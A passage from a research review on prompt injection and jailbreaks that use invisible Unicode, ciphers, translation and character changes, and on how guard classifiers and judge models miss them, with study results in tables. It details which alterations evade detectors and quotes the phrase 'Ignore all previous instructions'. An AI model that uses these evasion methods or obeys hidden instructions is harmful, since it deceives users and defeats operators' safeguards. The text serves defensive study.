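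His figures across both tool conditions support a narrower claim:

| Model | Compliance, zero-width characters | Compliance, Unicode Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 0.1% |

Haiku did slightly better with zero-width characters than with Tags, unlike the other two Anthropic models. GPT-4o-mini hardly complied, so the pattern for OpenAI depends almost entirely on GPT-5.2. Differences between individual models fit the data as well as differences between companies do.

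OpenAI may have removed the tag characters before they reached GPT-5.2, which would also explain the model's failure with Tags. With complete rules and a Python tool, Tags should have been easier to decode than the zero-width code, which uses several characters per letter, but no hint or tool could have helped if the characters never arrived. Aiersilan and colleagues infer this kind of filter for the GPT-5 series in ChatGPT. Graves used OpenAI's interface for developers, where the company may filter differently, and his data cannot show whether the characters were removed.

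Graves also ranks the models by compliance "with tools" and puts Claude Sonnet 4 first at 47.4%, but his main table gives 71.2%. The ranking figures look like mislabeled averages of the results with and without tools. Haiku's 0.8% and 49.2%, for example, average to the 25.0% in the ranking.

### Openly adversarial wording

"Ignore all previous instructions" is the best-known phrase in prompt injection, and developers have had years to train models against it. Graves found that including the phrase lowered compliance in Claude Opus 4, from 32.0% to 23.9%, and in GPT-5.2, from 11.8% to 6.1%. In Claude Sonnet 4, compliance rose from 43.7% to 59.6%. He suggests that the forceful phrasing may have triggered Sonnet's tendency to follow instructions.

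The comparison is probably uneven, because the adversarial instructions always came with complete decoding rules, while the rates for harmless wording appear to average all three levels of hint, including no hint. Graves's totals support this reading, since counting Haiku's harmless rate of 23.7% three times and its adversarial rate of 28.9% once gives an average of 25.0%, which matches its overall rate.

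One can roughly correct for this. Compliance without a hint was at most 11% with tools and 1.1% without, so it averaged no more than about 6%. Assuming equal numbers of replies in each condition, removing those cases gives an estimate for harmless wording with a hint:

| Model | Harmless wording, as published | Harmless wording with a hint (estimate) | Adversarial wording with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
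| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.7% | 32–36% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.0% | 45–48% | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 62–66% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.3% | under 0.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 15–18% | 6.1% |

On these estimates, the adversarial wording cut compliance by about half in Claude Opus 4 and by more than half in GPT-5.2. Sonnet's apparent increase disappears, so there is no good reason to think the wording made it more compliant. The remaining differences for Sonnet and Haiku are small enough to be chance. The estimates combine partial and complete hints, so a proper comparison would need the rates for complete rules alone.

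### What the trivia questions leave out

Graves deliberately used only harmless hidden instructions because he wanted to know whether models follow hidden instructions at all, so the experiment did not test refusal. A model that follows a hidden instruction to give a wrong trivia answer might still refuse to forward somebody's emails. The results also cannot show whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in visible text would comply if the same request were hidden.

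The grading adds some uncertainty. On control questions with no hidden text, models scored between 62% and 90%. Haiku's score fell from 82% to 62% when it had tools, and Graves attributes the drop to long replies that his word search misread. If the search misread control replies, it probably misread some others too. A reply with both answers also did not count as compliance, so a model that answered the question and then added the hidden word would look as if it had resisted.

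### Newer and open-weight models

All five models Graves tested have successors, but no one appears to have published a repeat of his experiment on newer models, or on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The closest thing to a replication is the study by Aiersilan and colleagues, but its purpose was to build a tool for teachers that hides an instruction in an assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the reply should open with a reminder about academic honesty and end with a fixed code phrase that the teacher can search for.

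Their test used only Unicode Tags and gave the models no hints. Each model received each of four assignments three times, and the researchers recorded whether the code phrase appeared anywhere in the reply. By 31 July 2026 they had tested 13 models or groups of models. Claude, Gemini, Grok and the open-weight Qwen3-235B produced the phrase in every trial. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 produced it in fewer than half of their trials, and six of the 13 never did.

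These rates are far higher than Graves's figures without hints, even for Claude models of the same generation. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Graves's hidden instruction competed with the visible question, whereas the teachers' instruction only asked for an addition to the answer. Graves excluded replies that satisfied both, while Aiersilan and colleagues counted the phrase wherever it appeared. A polite request about academic honesty may also seem more legitimate than an order to give a wrong answer. So the rate of about 1% without hints does not apply to every kind of hidden instruction.

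The newer study also has weaknesses. With 12 trials, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate below 80%, and a score of zero with a true rate of about 20%. Its ratings combine the researchers' measurements with company announcements and other people's security reports. The paper also gives Claude 3, 3.5 and 4 a single rating, which conflicts with Markopoulos's 2025 finding that Claude had protections. He may have tested a different version or product, or he may have counted it as protection when Claude could read the text but refused to act on it.

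Among the open-weight models, Qwen2.5-72B received the characters and never acted on them, while the larger and newer Qwen3-235B always did. Aiersilan and colleagues conclude that the ability to follow instructions made the difference. If so, improvements in general ability could make models more susceptible, though one pair of models is weak evidence. For Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral's Large and Medium models, they say the characters are lost in tokenization. A tokenizer that falls back on bytes would preserve them, so this explanation needs checking against the tokenizers, which anyone can inspect for an open-weight model.

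The strongest results for 2026 models come from a second experiment, on 5 August. The researchers sent two assignments to Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and varied what the student typed around the pasted text. The table shows how often the hidden instruction still worked. A few trials failed for technical reasons.

| What the student added | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
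|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| A request to ignore instructions in the pasted text | 1 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| A statement that the pasted block was data | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| The same statement, plus limits on the reply's format | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Only limits on the format: no preamble, reminders or closing line | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

When the student gave no warning about the pasted text, all 18 replies followed the invisible instruction. When the student said that the text had no authority, only 4 of 51 replies did. The models had treated everything in the user's message as coming from the user, which was a reasonable assumption until the user said otherwise. A person who doesn't suspect a hidden instruction has no reason to add such a warning.

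The last row shows that hidden instructions can win even when they conflict with a visible request. The student had visibly asked for no reminders and no closing line, but the two larger models added both. The reasoning displayed in the Grok app included both the conflict and the decision to follow the invisible text. The researchers suggest that these models prioritised a specific instruction over a general one about format. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the smaller model, followed the visible request.

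Aiersilan and colleagues also tried two other recent models through their chat products, and both behaved differently. GPT-5.6 Sol never produced the code phrase. A filter may have removed the hidden characters first, or the model may have received the instruction but not followed it. Claude Opus 5's reply pointed out the hidden characters, summarised the instructions they contained, and stated that it had not acted on them. The researchers do not report how many times they tried this, so the result shows that a model can recognise and expose an invisible instruction, but not how reliably Opus 5 does so.

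## Why safety training can miss encoded text

A model that can read an encoded request may still refuse it, depending on how widely its safety training applies. For several years, safety training appears to have covered fewer forms of text than models could read.

Most of the evidence comes from jailbreaks, in which the user sends the encoded request. Harmful requests are a convenient test because a model that refuses one in plain English should also refuse it when it is encoded. A planted instruction can use the same encodings.

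### Mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the standard explanation in *Jailbroken* and called it mismatched generalisation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection. The collection includes foreign languages, Morse code and Base64, a common way of writing computer data as letters and digits, so a large model learns to read some of them. The developer then uses far fewer examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The model still follows instructions written in the unusual forms, but it refuses harmful ones less reliably, so it may answer a harmful request.

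*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, a 2026 paper, attributes the weaker carry-over of safety training to the small amount of safety data, which makes a model prone to learning the particular patterns in its training examples. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of the commercial models they tested, so they inferred this part of the explanation from the models' behavior.

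They sent 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, to three models. In plain text, no model answered more than one of them. The results in Base64 were very different:

| Model | Answered | Refused | Unclear or off topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo seldom gave a harmful answer because it could not understand the question. GPT-4 could understand it, so it did worse on this test, even though OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The table overstates the effect of encoding the request because this version of the test also changed the form of the answer. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 answered 9% of requests, or three instead of one.

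Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models alone would not solve the problem. A model that learns to read a new form of text must also learn to refuse harmful requests written in it. Their example was ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code that GPT-4 could not follow reliably but a successor might. They argued that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This also applies to guard classifiers, because a classifier that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it.

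### Newer models read more

The first half of the prediction has held up. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 and recent GPT-5 models can communicate in a form of text that GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 turned into gibberish.

Whether refusals have kept up is less clear. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compared four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models, released between 2024 and 2026. A search program developed attacks against each model by combining strategies such as role play with several encodings, or with none. Another language model judged whether each reply was harmful. The attack success rate (ASR), here the share of the final attacks that drew a harmful reply, was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4.

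The newest and largest model did best, but the models did not improve steadily from one version to the next. Gemma 3 was also the weakest when Mitra sent the original harmful requests without any search, so its problem was not specific to encoded text. He suspects that adding image input disrupted its safety training, although Gemma 4 also accepts images. He treats the pattern as only suggestive because each model had just three runs. The study also mixes encodings with other strategies, so it cannot isolate the effect of encoding.

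### Translation as a test

Translation allows a cleaner comparison because it changes the form of a request but not its meaning. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a 2023 study by Yong, Menghini and Bach found that harmful requests got past one widely used model's safeguards less than 1% of the time in English, but 79% of the time when translated into low-resource languages (those with little training text).

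*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya et al., 2026), a study by Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, compared English and Korean versions of requests about weapons, terrorism and crime on 14 recent models. The Korean versions generally drew less harmful content than the English ones, partly because the jailbreak wording worked better in English. Without that wording, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open-source models were less safe. Korean is not a low-resource language, so the study does not show whether the gap found in 2023 has closed.

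Two other studies did test low-resource languages, and both found that models refused harmful requests much less often in them. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that the refusal rate, averaged across several model families, fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. *LSR* (2026) reports a drop from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages.

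In the first of these studies, the researchers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the lower-resource languages by looking at the models' internal activity. But this signal of harm led to a refusal less often than it did in English. That refines the explanation Wei and colleagues gave, because it suggests that a model's ability to recognize harm can transfer to a new language without its tendency to refuse.

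Low harm rates in an unfamiliar language can also mislead, because a model may give fewer harmful answers when it fails to understand the requests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested four small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Their rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across four lower-resource languages. The models could identify the goal of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the other languages. Of 200 sampled harmless replies in Chinese and Hindi, 40.0% were real refusals and 51.5% were failures to handle the language.

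For closed models and models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, real refusals were the most common type of harmless reply in every language. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found a similar contrast. Aya 101 seemed much safer in Yoruba than in English because it understood little Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved almost the same in both.

Together these results support a qualified version of the 2023 prediction. A model that cannot read a form of text cannot follow harmful instructions written in it, and learning to read it can make the model less safe until it also learns to refuse those instructions. Some models seem to have done so for translated text, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash in Yoruba, but in many others refusals still lag behind reading ability in low-resource languages. The translation results are weaker evidence about ciphers, because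 translated text is much closer to ordinary training data.

### Forty encoded requests on 14 models

Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues tested a wider range of unusual text in *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, a paper for an October 2025 workshop. They made 40 prompts by altering ten harmful requests from a public dataset in four ways each. They sent these to 14 models between April and June 2025 and labelled the replies by hand. The prompts are jailbreaks, although the paper calls them injections.

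| Alteration | Average success rate | Models that mostly refused | Models that failed most clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 46% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini | Grok 3 |
| Key words drawn as pictures made of keyboard characters | 45% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 2 9B, o3-mini, o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
| Request split into pieces | 52% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini | Most of the others |
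| Meaningless string added at the end | 38% | Grok 3, most GPT models | GPT-3.5 Turbo |

GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to all ten requests with drawn words, although it was then OpenAI's newest chat model. o3-mini and o4-mini, which came out around the same time and reason before they answer, mostly refused them. Grok 3 let most of the Base64 requests through but refused every request with a meaningless string. These uneven results suggest that a model's resistance to one alteration is a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

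The average success rates are much less informative, because Nguyen and colleagues counted any reply other than a refusal as a success, even if it was unclear or unrelated to the request. They report that two Llama models and Mistral-7B could not decode Base64 and gave unrelated replies. If all 30 replies from these three models were unrelated, they account for nearly half of the roughly 64 successes behind the 46% figure.

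The researchers did not send the ten requests in plain text, so it is unclear how much difference the alterations made. Ten requests per alteration is also a small sample for judging a single model, and they did not run the meaningless-string test on two models. They tested some models through programming interfaces and others through chat websites, which may apply their own filters. They list independent labelling by several people as a future improvement.

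### Refusing everything

A high refusal rate can also mislead, because a model that refuses every encoded message scores perfectly on a test made up only of harmful requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that studied résumés) therefore tested four open-weight models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Each model received every request in plain text and again with its letters swapped for lookalikes from other alphabets, inside a message saying that the text was encoded. The table gives the refusal rates.

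| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

The researchers measure how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones by its "harm gap", the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. Encoding the requests reduced Llama's harm gap from 82 percentage points to zero, because it refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones. Qwen still distinguished them fairly well, with a gap that fell from 81 points to 61. The four models look almost equally safe when compared only on encoded harmful requests, so that comparison misses this difference.

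The announcement caused most of Llama's refusals. When the same message surrounded unaltered text, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%. In Qwen, the announcement made almost no difference, and the altered letters caused the loss. Planted text may come without an announcement, so Llama's 99% refusal rate may not apply to it. A second encoding gave different results, so these figures do not describe encodings in general. They also do not describe frontier models, because all four models are small.

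### Whether the answers are useful

The main objection to high success figures is that a model may agree to help and then give a useless answer. It can make mistakes in decoding the request, working out what to say, or encoding its reply, which it sometimes has to do. Wei and colleagues did not score answer quality, but they noted that the answers often seemed informative and accurate.

Fewer attacks count as successful when replies are scored for harm as well as refusal. In Mitra's study, between 33.9% and 68.7% of attacks avoided a refusal, two to three times as many as produced a harmful reply. The harmful labels are also uncertain, because a larger judge model gave the same label to only 34 of the 46 replies it checked.

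*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) scored replies to 150 harmful requests in Base64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only about a fifth of the replies from two Qwen2.5 models scored above 0.3. The researchers dropped Llama-3.1-8B from the test because it could not decode Base64.

Stronger models lose much less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a paper from Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, to harmless multiple-choice science questions with known answers. They compared each model's accuracy with and without the jailbreak. If A is the accuracy on plain questions and J the accuracy under the jailbreak, then

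relative loss = (A − J) / A.

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. These losses are relative, so a drop from 60% to 40% counts as a loss of one third. Much of the difference between models arose because the more capable ones could read ciphers that Haiku could not. Losses were also larger on questions that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across the models on the test that needed the most and 12.0% on the test that needed the least.

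Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, so their losses are close to the smallest an attacker could expect. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions can also hide some of the loss. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, even a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful had an average loss of 40%.

The experiment measures how well a model answers under a jailbreak, separately from whether it would refuse a harmful question. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Still, the objection is much weaker for frontier models than it was for the models of 2023, and weaker still for many planted instructions. Recommending a plant sale takes far less reasoning than answering a hard biology question, so a model could probably decode and follow a short instruction like that without much loss.

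### Training and reasoning as remedies

If safety training covers too few forms of text, developers can also train the model on harmful requests in ciphers and other languages, and reward it for refusing. They can also have the model reason about a request after decoding it, because the request is then in ordinary words, which the existing safety training covers.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in one form may teach it to refuse that form regardless of content. Wei and colleagues saw signs of this in Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role play. The model refused every harmful role-play request in their test, but it also refused a harmless one, and other kinds of attack still worked. Developers who add harmful encoded requests to training therefore need to add harmless encoded requests too.

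Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of one published training recipe, the one used for Tülu 3. The first stage trains the model on example answers, the second on comparisons between better and worse answers, and the third with rewards for answers that a program can check. The recipe also includes harmless requests chosen to reduce needless refusals. The developers released the model after each stage, so the researchers could run the same test on all three versions.

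Between the first and last versions, the harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points for plain text. For text with lookalike letters, it rose from 20 to 46 points, mainly because the model refused fewer harmless requests. The improvement on plain text therefore carried over to encoded text, but the harm gap for encoded requests was still about 34 points smaller. The usual measure, the refusal rate for encoded harmful requests, did not show this improvement. It fell from 99% to 94%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

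This was a test of general training, so it does not show how much more a model would gain from encoded examples. A direct test would train a model on some encodings and then measure its harm gap on others that were absent from its safety training. Without unfamiliar encodings, a good score might only mean that the developer had fixed the specific weaknesses being tested.

The evidence that reasoning helps is less direct. Nguyen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash could decode Base64 and responded to the harmful requests with warnings. OpenAI's reasoning models also did better than GPT-4.1 on several alterations. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Reasoning also has a drawback if the refusal fails, because Zhu and colleagues found that it helped jailbroken models keep their accuracy.

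A filter that screens static text cannot judge content that becomes readable only later, such as an encrypted instruction that the assistant decrypts while it works. Reasoning after decoding has an advantage here because the assistant can then read the instruction.

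## Guard classifiers and small changes to the text

A guard classifier labels a text without responding to it, so it can be much smaller and cheaper to run than the model it protects. A small classifier can also process fewer forms of text, and researchers have found many minor changes to a prompt that switch its label from unsafe to safe. Most tests of classifiers do not measure whether the larger model can still follow the changed prompt.

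### Scores and thresholds

Most guard classifiers are language models fine-tuned on labelled examples. The classifier splits the text into tokens with its own tokenizer, which may differ from the protected model's, and computes a score from the tokens, usually between 0 and 1. The surrounding software blocks the text if the score is above a threshold.

A lower threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, measured both errors for the second version of Protect AI's open-source injection detector. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it caught 85.8% of injections and wrongly flagged 21.6% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as questions about security or system prompts. Lowering the threshold to 0.002 raised the detection rate to 91.3% and the false alarm rate to 32.2%.

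A threshold that works for one kind of attack may fail on another. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a fast classifier that, at a threshold of 0.25, caught all 100 of its Base64 test prompts but none of 60 prompts that broke a harmful request into structured parts. Those 60 prompts had an average score of 0.05, and a threshold of 0.03 caught all of them. An operator who had never seen this kind of attack would have had no reason to set the threshold that low.

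False alarms also matter more than their rate suggests, because attacks are rare. If p is the share of messages that are attacks, r the share of attacks caught and f the share of harmless messages flagged, then the share of alarms that are correct is

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

One detector that Shire and Kim trained caught 98.4% of injections while flagging 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. If one message in 1,000 were an injection, then among 100,000 messages the detector would catch about 98 of the 100 injections and flag 999 harmless messages, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Shire and Kim chose a different threshold for this detector, at which they put the share of correct alarms at 7%.

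### What the filter cannot read

The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" but has a different code point. When someone replaces the Latin letter with the Cyrillic one, the tokenizer splits a familiar word into rare fragments that a small classifier has learned very little about.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured the effect of such changes on a related task, detecting AI-written text. A small detector caught all the unaltered texts but missed 13% of them when 5% of their characters, about 15 per text, were replaced with lookalikes. Replacing 20% of the characters raised the share missed to 41%, and replacing more made no further difference.

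A large model has usually seen far more misspelled, decorated and foreign text in pretraining than a filter has, so it can often work out the words. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) point out that developers may train a filter and a model on entirely different data. The filter may also accept shorter inputs or support fewer tokens. *Jailbroken* warned about this gap between filter and model.

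In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data. The larger ones caught more jailbreaks, and when they screened inputs, their performance dropped less on kinds of jailbreak absent from their training data. Adding more kinds of altered text to the training data generally helped too.

However, training on altered text does not remove the problem from a small classifier. The training data for *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a compact guard model, included 6,163 examples with random capital letters. Random capitals still raised its miss rate from 4.1% to 13.6% and its false alarm rate from 1.6% to 19.3%. Writing a request entirely in capitals, as someone might by leaving caps lock on, raised the false alarm rate to 17.3%.

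### Six detectors and twelve kinds of change

Hackett and colleagues, from the security company Mindgard and from Lancaster University, tested six detectors on 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. A program rewrote each prompt in 12 ways, for example by adding accents, reversing the text or inserting invisible characters. They counted an attack as successful if the detector labelled the changed prompt as benign, so their attack success rate is a miss rate. The table compares it with the miss rates on unchanged prompts, calculated from detection rates in the paper's appendix.

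| Detector | Injections missed, unchanged | Injections missed, changed | Jailbreaks missed, unchanged | Jailbreaks missed, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield (Microsoft) | 41.1% | 71.98% | 10.3% | 60.15% |
| Protect AI v1 | 61.7% | 77.32% | 1.3% | 51.39% |
| Protect AI v2 | 15.9% | 20.26% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 0.2% | 70.44% | 0% | 73.08% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.9% | 87.95% | 0% | 91.67% |
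| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect (Nvidia) | Not tested | Not tested | 12.8% | 72.54% |

The Meta and Vijil detectors caught nearly every unchanged prompt, so the changes caused almost all of their misses. Protect AI v1 missed most injections even when they were unchanged, so its 77% is much weaker evidence of the changes' effect.

The two injection columns also seem to cover different prompts. The percentages for the unchanged prompts correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 650, not 476. The collection held 650 prompts before Hackett and colleagues removed 174 jailbreaks. Depending on which prompts they removed, Azure Prompt Shield missed between 20% and 56% of the 476 injections in their original form, and Protect AI v1 missed between 48% and 84%. The changes to the text clearly weakened Azure Prompt Shield on average, but they may not have weakened Protect AI v1 at all.

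The kind of change mattered as much as the detector. These are averages across the detectors:

| Change | Injections missed | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Text stored in emoji variation selectors | 100% | 100% |
| Text written in Unicode Tags | 90.15% | 81.79% |
| Letters swapped for digits | 81.18% | 94.62% |
| Text running right to left | 78.69% | 99.23% |
| Upside-down letters | 63.54% | 100% |
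| Characters deleted at random | 26.82% | 7.95% |

Accents, lookalike letters, zero-width characters, underlining and full-width letters averaged between 44% and 76%.

Variation selectors are invisible characters that normally select which version of an emoji a program draws. Like Unicode Tags, they can encode a whole hidden message. If a detector's tokenizer discards them, or the detector has learned nothing about them, it has only an ordinary emoji to classify, and "benign" is a reasonable label. Stripping invisible characters before screening would remove both kinds of hidden message, but it would not affect digits or reversed text.

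Protect AI v2 did much better than the rest. It missed every prompt stored in variation selectors, so its miss rate on the other 11 kinds of change must have averaged about 13%, which is no worse than its rate on unchanged prompts. The researchers tested only attacks, so they did not measure how much harmless text Protect AI v2 would have blocked.

### Whether the changed prompts still worked

Hackett and colleagues placed the detectors in front of GPT-4o-mini and state in their abstract that the attacks kept their "adversarial utility". They checked this themselves but do not report how often GPT-4o-mini followed the changed prompts. They call for more rigorous measurement in their limitations section.

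Some of the 12 kinds of change may not have worked. In Graves's Reverse CAPTCHA experiment, the same model followed only 0.1% of the instructions written in Unicode Tags, even though most of his test cases included a hint about the hidden text. The tasks differed, and OpenAI may have changed its input filtering between the two studies, but a 90% miss rate for Tags does not mean that 90% of such attacks would have succeeded. Swapped digits and accents are a more serious concern because many models can read them easily.

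The paper also tested eight methods that change words instead of characters. They estimate which words most affect the detector's verdict and replace them with synonyms or misspellings until the label changes. For injections, the ranking of the detectors was very different:

| Detector | Injections missed, changed characters | Injections missed, changed words |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v1 | 77.32% | 95.18% |
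| Protect AI v2 | 20.26% | 67.87% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 71.98% | 62.91% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 87.95% | 14.76% |
| Prompt Guard | 70.44% | 2.76% |

Protect AI v2 was best at resisting character changes, but word changes got past it two times in three. Resistance to one kind of change was a poor guide to resistance to another. The same was true when Nguyen and colleagues tested language models on four alterations.

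These attacks work best when the attacker can see the detector's scores, which Azure Prompt Shield does not reveal. Hackett and colleagues therefore ranked the words with Protect AI v2, which anyone can download, and used the rankings to attack Prompt Shield. The rankings helped seven of the eight methods get more injections past it, by at most about ten percentage points.

Some of the replacements changed the request itself. One turned a demand for "sensitive" information about a patient into a demand for "specific" information. A detector that passes the second version has arguably not made a mistake, since a doctor might ask the same thing. Another method changed "I demand" to "I postulate", which is odd but understandable. Because we don't know how many changed prompts kept their original purpose, the figures for changed words are an upper limit on successful attacks.

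### Split words and judge models

Some guard classifiers are full language models that judge an assistant's answer before the user receives it. *Emoji Attack* (Wei, Liu and Erichson, 2025; first released in 2024) showed that inserting symbols can shift these judges' verdicts too. Its lead author is not the Wei who led *Jailbroken*.

Token segmentation bias is a weakness in judge models, which check whether another model's answers are harmful. A space or symbol in the middle of a word makes the tokenizer split the word into different pieces. Each piece has its own embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning to the model, and these embeddings may be very different from the embedding of the whole word. The judge can then label a harmful answer as safe.

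The researchers collected 1,432 harmful answers and measured how many each judge flagged, first as written, then with words split by a space, and then with an emoji inserted where it should distort the embeddings most.

| Judge | As written | Words split by a space | Emoji inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 81.3% | 64.6% | 35.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 79.1% | 72.4% | 51.3% |
| ShieldLM | 78.4% | 40.0% | 3.0% |
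| WildGuard | 93.2% | 61.2% | 56.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3% | 78.9% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Gemini | 91.3% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Claude | 97.0% | 97.1% | 97.7% |

The first four are open-source models built for moderation, and all of them got worse. The commercial models held steady or flagged more. Wei, Liu and Erichson suggest this may be because these models had been trained on similar material.

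Because an attacker cannot normally edit an assistant's answer before the judge reads it, the researchers added a request for emoji to existing jailbreaks and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the answers. Across ten judges, the average share of answers flagged fell from 62.4% to 50.4%, and most commercial models also flagged fewer. The emoji may not explain the whole fall, since GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote new answers for this test and some may have been less harmful. An innocent-looking emoji lowered the flag rate of most commercial judges, while a hostile one often raised it, so these models were responding partly to what the emoji meant.

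All of these judges have since had successors, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

### Newer tests of detectors

Shire and Kim tested four current detectors on a collection that included 405 injections with swapped digits, lookalike letters or zero-width characters. They also used 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

| Detector | Injections caught, whole test set | Injections caught, changed characters | Harmless prompts flagged |
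|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 85.8% | 90.6% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.9% | 32.4% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 48.4% | 18.0% |

Changing characters made little difference in this test. The two columns of caught injections do not compare the same prompts before and after a change, so the small improvements do not mean that altering a prompt makes it easier to catch. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could try again after each failure. Still, Protect AI v2's result agrees with Hackett and colleagues' findings on visible changes.

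Llama Guard 3-1B, a model trained to recognise harmful content in general, caught fewer than half of the injections, even in a test that did not focus on changed characters. PromptGuard 2 caught only 37%. Its predecessor, the Meta detector tested in 2025, caught nearly every unchanged attack, but this does not show that the newer version is worse, because the two studies used different prompts and the 2025 study did not measure false alarms.

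False alarms seem to be the harder problem for detectors that specialise in injections. The best one that Shire and Kim trained flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31.4% of harmless prompts about security and related subjects from public collections. Many of these false alarms scored above 0.9, too high for any sensible change to the threshold to let them through. A simpler detector, whose workings the researchers could inspect, gave high scores to words such as "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden". It flagged a prompt asking why a phrase telling a model to disregard its system prompt is risky.

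Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data. This cut the best detector's false alarm rate from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. The detector had learned to recognise the researchers' own style of harmless prompt, but little about harmless prompts in general.

Good scores on altered attacks could have a similar explanation. In *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, Mashaido and Das (2026) tested several small detectors that labelled obfuscated prompts almost perfectly. Inside the detectors, the representations of clean and obfuscated prompts nearly overlapped in places, and the same was true of larger detectors. They take this as a sign of fragility that does not show up in ordinary scores. The overlap is a reason to test detectors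 on unfamiliar changes, but it is not itself evidence that they miss attacks.

### Constitutional Classifiers

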